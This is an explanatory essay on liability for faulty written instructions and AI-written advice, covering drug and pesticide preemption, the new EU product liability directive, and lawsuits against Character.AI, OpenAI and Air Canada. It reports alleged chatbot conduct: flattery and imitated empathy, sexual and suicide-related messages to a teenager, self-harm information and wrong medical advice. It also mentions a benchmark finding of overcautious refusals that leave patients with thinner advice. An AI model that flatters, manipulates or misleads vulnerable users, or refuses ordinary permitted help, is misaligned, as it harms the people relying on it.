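Companies often defend a label by arguing that a regulator approved it. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine, and the clinic gave her the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by quick injection, intended for a vein. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The approved label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to use a slow drip, which is much safer. A jury found for Levine. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that federal law preempted, or overrode, her claim because the FDA had approved the label.

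The US Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). FDA rules allow a company to strengthen a drug's warning first and get approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have obeyed both state and federal law. To win, the company would have needed clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change. For brand-name prescription drugs, FDA approval of a label is therefore a minimum standard, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the label. Makers of generic drugs have more protection because they must copy the brand's label. The Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that federal law preempts failure-to-warn claims against them.

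Pesticide makers now have strong protection as well. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years, developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved that label and had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026).

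Two differences between pesticide law and prescription drug law explain the result. Pesticide law expressly forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Manufacturers also can't add a warning about a health hazard until the EPA approves it, so the jury had in effect punished Monsanto for using the label it was legally required to use. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She argued that Durnell's claim only repeated the existing federal rule against labels that lack a necessary warning, and that approval of a label isn't itself a requirement.

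A claim like the one in *Hubbard-Hall* would now probably fail if the EPA had approved the label without a skull and crossbones. Similarly, in the majority's example, a claimant can't win by arguing for DANGER if the EPA's rules require the word CAUTION on a pesticide. But the protection covers only the approved text. If a company's redraft dropped a warning that the EPA had approved, the company could hardly say that federal law required the omission.

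The law firm Dechert writes that the ruling's analysis also applies to similar statutes on over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods. This may matter less for drugs and cosmetics, because their statutes also preserve claims under state product liability law. Most of the instructions discussed earlier, such as a mixer manual, a hospital's discharge instructions or a chatbot's answer, have no approved label, so their writers can't use this defence.

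### Instructions and proof under the new EU directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces the product liability rules of 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. It has no separate claim for failure to warn. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, labelling, and instructions for assembly, installation, use and maintenance. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people the product is for, so directions for parents of sick children have to suit those parents.

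Like the American *Restatement*, the Directive does not let a company make up for a design problem with a warning. Its preamble says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it, but the Directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. For a manual, this could include the hazard analysis, earlier drafts and user test results. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts must also be able to order a company to present the evidence in an understandable form. This goes well beyond existing practice in some countries.

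The court must also presume certain facts, unless the company disproves them:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
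| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that the fact is likely |

The mandatory safety rules could especially help people hurt by bad instructions. EU law requires a machine's instructions to cover its residual risks, so a court would probably presume a defect if the manual didn't mention the mixer's turning blades. Because a hand injury is typical of that defect, the court could also presume that the defect caused the injury. This second presumption resembles an American heeding presumption, and the manufacturer could try to rebut it by showing that the cleaner already knew to wait.

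### National laws around the start date

Member states must write the Directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought that date forward by one day. Products that went on the market earlier stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years. Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes.

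Many countries were behind schedule. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith placed the 27 member states in these groups:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
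| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the government's bill on 19 November, but the law would only take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

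The national laws will also differ in substance, although the Directive mostly forbids stricter or weaker rules. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep companies liable even for dangers that science could not have revealed when the product went on sale, whereas Germany generally lets them use this as a defence. A Finnish claimant could therefore win even if nobody could have known to include the danger in the manual. The Finnish and Swedish proposals also use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

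If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but they can't always read a new presumption into an old statute. For a while, two people hurt by the same machine with the same manual may therefore have very different chances of winning, depending on where they sue.

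## Who is liable when the written advice is wrong

The companies in the previous section sold a product and were liable for the text that came with it. But a company whose chatbot tells a parent how much syrup to give hasn't sold the syrup. Courts faced a similar problem with books, flight charts and newspapers long before language models, and those decisions now shape the arguments over AI.

### Books, charts and newspapers

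In 1988 two people ate wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had distributed the book in the United States but had neither written nor edited it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Putnam. It said that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas and expression are not. It feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing what they know.

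The readers proposed a narrower rule that would impose strict liability only for books that teach a dangerous physical activity. The court saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live. It also held that publishers have no duty to check a book's facts, so the negligence claim failed. Putnam didn't have to warn that the book might be incomplete either, because it couldn't know what to warn about without checking the text. Other courts had already ruled for the publishers of a nursing textbook, a diet book and a metalworking guide whose readers came to harm.

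Courts treated flight charts differently. In four cases between 1981 and 1985, appeals courts held that charts made by the company Jeppesen were products. The charts had very different faults.

| Case | Fault in the chart |
|---|---|
| *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) | Correct figures, but two views with different scales looked as if they had the same one |
| *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983) | A landing aid that the airport didn't have |
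| *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) | An accurate picture of the government's own faulty procedure |
| *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985) | The highest ground near the airport was missing |

In *Saloomey*, the pilot diverted to a West Virginia airport because his chart showed a full instrument landing system there, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co*. Jeppesen argued that it provided a service, but the court replied that it mass-produced the charts. *Spatial Products* (2008), a legal blog post, explains that the jury in *Brocklesby* considered warranty, negligence and strict liability. Jeppesen had drawn the chart from government data, but the court held the company responsible for the finished chart.

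The Ninth Circuit compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and compared the mushroom book to a book on how to use a compass. It added that software might also be treated like a compass if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

In Europe's leading case, an Austrian newspaper's herbal medicine column told readers to leave grated horseradish on a sore joint for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a severe skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service that the paper merely carried and was unrelated to how the newspaper itself was presented or used.

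The court did not rule out claims based on fault. But this reader's claim had already failed in Austria because the trial court found that the publisher had not been negligent, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

### How the older cases apply to AI-written advice

A manufacturer with a faulty manual can't rely on the cases that publishers won. The dough mixer's manual tells people how to use the mixer it comes with, so a mistake in the manual makes the mixer less safe. The full judgment in *VI v KRONE* (2021) explains that, under the old EU directive, whether a product was defective depended partly on "the presentation of the product". American courts reach the same result through failure to warn. Both rules apply whether or not a model wrote the first draft. A repair guide that another company sells separately would be closer to the mushroom book.

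The *Aetna* and *Fluor* cases are also relevant to manuals, even if manuals don't count as products. A draft's layout can mislead even when every figure is correct, and leaving out a hazard can matter as much as making a false statement.

A chatbot's dosing answer is harder to classify. Like the mushroom book, it consists of words about something else, but a parent uses it more like a chart, as a precise figure to act on at once. If the parent gives the child's weight and the strength of the syrup, and the chatbot answers 15 mL instead of 5 mL, the mistake looks like a software calculation error. If the parent asks whether fevers need treatment at all, the answer looks more like a page from a book. The chart cases therefore seem to fit the dose better, and *Winter* the general discussion, even if both appear in one conversation.

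The negligence reasoning in *Winter* fits chatbots poorly in either case, because Putnam published someone else's text, whereas a chatbot company's own system composes the answer. It is less clear how the argument from mass production applies. Each answer is made for one person, as in a consultation with a pharmacist, but the same model produces answers for millions of people.

The EU has partly settled the matter by statute. Directive 2024/2853, whose rules on defects the previous section described, expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble names AI systems as an example and treats their developers as manufacturers. But the preamble also says that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product.

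A developer will probably argue that a chatbot's answer is information, like the horseradish column. The better reply is that a chatbot produces text, whereas an e-book reader only displays it, so a dangerous answer can be evidence that the software is defective. No court has ruled on this yet, because the Directive is only now taking effect.

### What the Garcia order decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is one of the few American cases in which a judge has ruled on whether a chatbot app is a product. A Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on its app, Character.AI. The company said product liability law doesn't apply to a service "or to intangible content and ideas", according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides on the case.

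In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. A California state court had found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state had examined platforms one feature at a time and allowed some product liability claims.

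The judge then separated the app's design from what its characters said. The mother's complaints about design were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content. Her complaints about what the characters said concerned sexual messages and remarks about suicide. The judge held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

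Commentators disagree about how much this decided:

- The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by the mother's lawyers, calls the decision historic and says that it reached the core issue of whether the language model is a defective product.
- Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.
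- Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, a law firm's account, describes a court that wrestled with the choice between product and service.

The order supports the narrower readings. It concerned the app, not every language model, and it didn't find the app defective. At that stage a judge must assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide only whether they could support a claim. A trial judge's order also doesn't bind other courts, and the parties settled before a trial or an appeal.

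The line between design and expression is difficult to apply to instructions because the same injury can lead to either kind of complaint. A parent could complain that the chatbot said to give 15 mL, which concerns expression, or that it gives doses without asking for the child's weight, which concerns design. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If that reasoning is enough, almost any wrong answer counts as a design defect, since developers design the system that produced it.

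Under a stricter test, the claimant would have to name a design change that would have prevented the harm without banning a topic or an opinion. Asking for the child's weight or copying doses from an approved database would qualify, but "it should have given the right answer" would not. Judge Conway didn't adopt this test, although it would fit the usual American requirement that a claimant show a reasonable alternative design.

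### The California cases against OpenAI

The largest group of American cases is in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered that 12 lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated under one judge. The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused further challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and a bank suing in another case opposed it.

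By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most of them allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service remains a central question in the litigation. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law.

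Most of these cases concern psychological harm more than faulty instructions. The first plaintiffs blamed features such as a lasting memory of personal details, imitation of human empathy, and flattery. But some claims are also relevant to instructions. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs also say that OpenAI failed to warn users and that ChatGPT gave people information about how to harm themselves. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product rather than a service would help people injured by its medical advice, at least in California, because they would otherwise have to prove carelessness.

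*OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (Courthouse News) reports that a federal judge also refused to pause or dismiss a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide. The judge decided only that the suit didn't overlap enough with a state case to justify waiting. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the allegations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

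The cases of Scott Winters and Bowen Wan are closer to conventional claims about bad instructions. Winters, who survived a blood clot in his lungs, says that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice made him delay care. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. Wan died after reducing her epilepsy medicine, and her parents allege negligence and the unlicensed practice of medicine.

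The claim about unlicensed practice treats the company as an unqualified doctor rather than the maker of a faulty machine. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, an insurer similarly accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* uses that case to show how professional liability might apply to AI.

Lack of a licence doesn't by itself prove that advice was careless. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a patient paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor still had to prove a lack of skill. A later New York law made unlicensed practice initial evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. Wan's parents may therefore need to show that a competent doctor would not have given the same advice.

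### Free speech and Section 230

Developers argue that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, also protects a chatbot's answers. Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the app's output was speech. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to AI. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory.

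Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, developers may be liable for some of them. Courts have held companies liable for the wording of their labels and manuals for over a century. A doctor who carelessly prescribes ten times the right dose can't escape liability by arguing that the prescription was speech. The free-speech argument is much weaker when a chatbot gives one person a dose to take than it is against strict liability for general information, which was the court's concern in *Winter*.

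Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the provider of an online service may not be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protects a forum when a member posts a dangerous dosage. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal, says Section 230 doesn't cover ChatGPT's output because OpenAI is the publisher. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023 during Supreme Court arguments in a case about YouTube, but the Court didn't decide the point.

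A developer could reply that a model learned everything from other people's text. This defence seems weak, because the law doesn't protect anyone who helps create or develop the information, and a model composes its own sentences. The defence would be stronger for a chatbot that searches the web and quotes a page word for word. It wouldn't help a manufacturer, since the manual is the manufacturer's own text.

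### Terms of use and disclaimers

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as a party to a lawsuit. In its defense, OpenAI cited its terms of use, which warned that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable" and called for care in high-stakes contexts, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). OpenAI also pointed out that the user who received the false statement knew it was untrue. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, 2025).

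That result doesn't transfer easily to injuries. A false statement damages someone's reputation only if a reader could take it as fact, so a disclaimer bears directly on whether the statement was defamatory. But a parent who gives a child 15 mL because of a model's answer clearly believed it.

Contract terms also offer little protection against claims for physical harm. Under the 1998 *Restatement*, a seller's disclaimer doesn't bar a valid product liability claim for injury caused by a new product. The EU's new Directive stops companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. Many of the people at risk never agreed to any terms. The child didn't open a ChatGPT account, and the cleaner who loses a finger in the mixer has no contract with the company whose model drafted the manual.

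A disclaimer can still matter as a warning. A court would then ask whether it was adequate, and the experiments described earlier suggest that a general caution often isn't. A parent who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't learn which answers are dangerous or how to check them, as they would from "Compare this dose with the label before you give it." The rest of the conversation could also weaken a disclaimer, as the word "Safety" on a can of cleaning fluid weakened its caution in *Maize v. Atlantic Refining*. If ChatGPT stopped telling Winters to see a physician, as he alleges, OpenAI can hardly rely on its terms of use alone.

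In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the page it linked to said that passengers couldn't apply after travelling. Air Canada defended itself by pointing to the correct information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

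The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a fare rather than an injury. But its reasoning applies at least as strongly to a pharmacy whose chatbot gives the wrong dose when the correct leaflet is one click away.

### Blaming the AI or the user

The tribunal also took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this a remarkable submission and rejected it. California has since ruled out a similar argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

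The law mainly stops companies from escaping liability by blaming the model. A manufacturer can't defend itself just by saying that the AI left out the warning, though it can argue that the developer sold it a defective drafting tool. A claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else.

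Foreseeability is a more serious defence. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But people who ask for a dose usually state their plan openly, as Wan did. Judge Conway also found that a company releasing an app despite known risks may owe its users a duty of care, because it created the risks and can control them.

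Disputing causation is probably the best defence in many medical cases, because the person asking is often already ill, as Wan was, and the illness might have caused the same harm without the chatbot. Causation is easier to prove when following the advice is itself harmful. If a chatbot's answer gives three times the right dose and a healthy child takes it, the conversation and a blood test may be enough to prove it.

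Chat records also remove a common obstacle for claimants in warning cases. Judge Conway noted that under Florida law, a claimant who never read a product's warning can't show that a better one would have helped. A user who replies to an answer has almost certainly read it. But the record can help the company too, for example if it shows that the user ignored repeated advice to call a doctor.

Users can also share the blame. In most American states, a court reduces an adult's compensation in proportion to their share of the fault. If a jury puts the cleaner's loss at $500,000 and finds the cleaner 10% at fault for ignoring a guard, the award falls to $450,000. A parent's carelessness generally doesn't reduce a child's claim, but in some states the jury can assign part of the fault to the parent, which lowers what the company has to pay.

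### Who would pay for a faulty manual

Suppose a model drafts the mixer manual, an engineer approves it, and a cleaner loses a finger because the published version omits the 20-second wait before opening the lid.

The manufacturer is the obvious defendant because it sold the mixer, put its name on the manual and had the hazard analysis. The cleaner could claim failure to warn in the United States, or that the mixer was defective in the EU. Having used a model to write the draft is not a defence in either place. A record of careful checks would help against a negligence claim but much less against a strict liability claim.

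The cleaner usually can't sue their own employer in the United States, even if the employer's cleaning procedure repeated the omission. Workers' compensation pays fixed benefits without proof of fault and, in exchange, bars most lawsuits against the employer, though regulators can still fine it. This bar matters most when an employer drafts its own procedure. If an AI-written lockout procedure omits a second power supply and no machine manual is at fault, the model's developer may be the only company the worker can sue.

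If the engineer who reviewed the manual works for the manufacturer, the manufacturer normally pays for the engineer's mistakes. An outside consultant could be liable for taking less care than a competent engineer would. The studies of automation bias make that standard awkward to apply, because a reviewer who missed the omission could argue that most competent people would have missed it too. A court might accept this and still find that the manufacturer was careless to depend on a single tired reader.

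A developer's position is strongest when it supplies only a component of the finished product. The court in *Garcia* also applied Florida's rule that a component supplier is liable for the finished product only if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into a product that became defective as a result. Judge Conway let the claim against Google continue because the mother alleged that Google had contributed its own models and computing infrastructure to Character.AI. Publishing similar technology would not have been enough on its own.

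The order cited a 2010 decision in which a court refused to treat the wording of a drug label as a component, after generic drug makers copied that wording from brand-name companies. The developer of a drafting model could similarly argue that its model's text is not a component, and that a manual containing the text contains no part of the model. This argument would be weaker if the manufacturer built the model into the mixer's control panel to answer cleaners' questions. The model would then be part of the machine, and under the EU Directive its developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component.

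### Who would pay for a chatbot's wrong dose

Now suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much syrup to give a 12 kg child and is told 15 mL. Nobody reviews the answer, so liability depends on who runs the chatbot. The table compares the two cases, assuming the parent uses a pharmacy's chatbot built on another company's model.

| Party | Mixer manual | Syrup answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Manufacturer, for a defective product or negligence | Pharmacy, for negligent advice or perhaps a defective app |
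| Reviewer | Engineer, or the firm that employs them | None |
| Developer | Probably not liable unless it knew of a fault or promised more | Possibly liable for a defective model |
| User | Cleaner may share the fault | Parent may share the fault |
| Syrup maker | None | Not liable if its own label was right |

The pharmacy is in the same position as Air Canada, except that its patient relies on its expertise. The pharmacy chose the model, wrote the prompt and offered the answer under its own name. It could also have fixed the problem easily, because the approved dose is in its database. If it sells the chatbot as an app in the EU under its own brand, it may count as the manufacturer.

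The developer faces a greater risk of liability here than in the manual case, because its model is running inside the product when the injury happens. Under the EU Directive, if both companies are liable, the injured person could claim full compensation from either one and leave them to divide the cost. In the United States, the rules on shared liability vary by state.

When a parent asks ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, so there is no other company to blame. This simplifies the dispute but doesn't guarantee compensation. If an American court treats the answer as a service, the parent has to prove that OpenAI was careless. One wrong dose among millions of good answers might not prove this, but test results that revealed the fault before release probably would.

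When a doctor signs a model's draft, the doctor and hospital owe the patient ordinary professional care, and the signature makes them the natural defendants. The developer might compare itself to a drug company under the learned intermediary rule and say that it warned the doctor to check every draft. That comparison is imperfect because the rule assumes that the doctor exercises independent judgment, and a tool that encourages doctors to accept its drafts weakens that assumption.

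### Whether the deployer or the developer should bear most of the cost

The main argument for making the deployer liable is that it knows the hazards and decides whether to release the text. Only the mixer's manufacturer knows that the blades turn for 20 seconds, and the developer could not learn this by working on the model. The deployer also knows its readers, can run a user test, and earns money from the product. If it could pass the cost of an injury to the developer, it would have less reason to pay for a competent reviewer.

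A developer also can't inspect every manual, recipe and work procedure that people draft with its model. If it were liable for all of them, it might refuse any request that touched on danger. Gringras's benchmark showed how such caution can leave patients with less complete advice than doctors get. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about holding authors and publishers liable.

The case for holding the developer liable rests on faults that many deployers share. Suppose a model tends to drop waiting times when it shortens cleaning instructions, and 1,000 manufacturers use it. If each spends $2,000 finding and correcting the fault, they spend $2 million in total, whereas the developer might fix it once for $200,000. The developer also sees complaints from many customers, so it can recognise a pattern where any one customer would see an isolated mistake.

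Small deployers may not be able to pay, either. An injured customer of the Michigan drug maker, for example, might have recovered little. Developers usually write the contracts and limit their own liability in them, so a deployer that pays an injured person may be unable to recover the money from the developer. A clinic with five staff probably can't negotiate better terms the way a large manufacturer can.

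For manuals and work procedures, the argument for holding the deployer liable is stronger, because most of the dangerous omissions will involve facts that only the deployer has. The developer should share liability if it knew of a recurring fault and didn't disclose it, or if it advertised that customers could publish drafts without review. Existing law can mostly do this, since a misleading promise or a concealed defect can support a claim without a new rule about AI.

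When a chatbot advises the public directly, only its developer can test the system, look for patterns in complaints and change the answers. Users can be careless, but someone who has to ask for the right dose can't easily tell whether the answer is wrong. It seems fair in this case for the developer to bear most of the liability, though its share could be reduced when a user ignores a clear and specific warning.

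A business that builds its own chatbot on a developer's model falls in between. The injured person should be able to claim from the business without first working out whether the prompt or the model caused the error. The two companies have the logs and can argue about the cause afterwards, though they may not find a precise answer. In the *Aetna* case, the trial judge found that the chart was the main cause of the crash and that the airline was also at fault, but the pilots were not. The judge remarked that no formula existed for dividing the blame.
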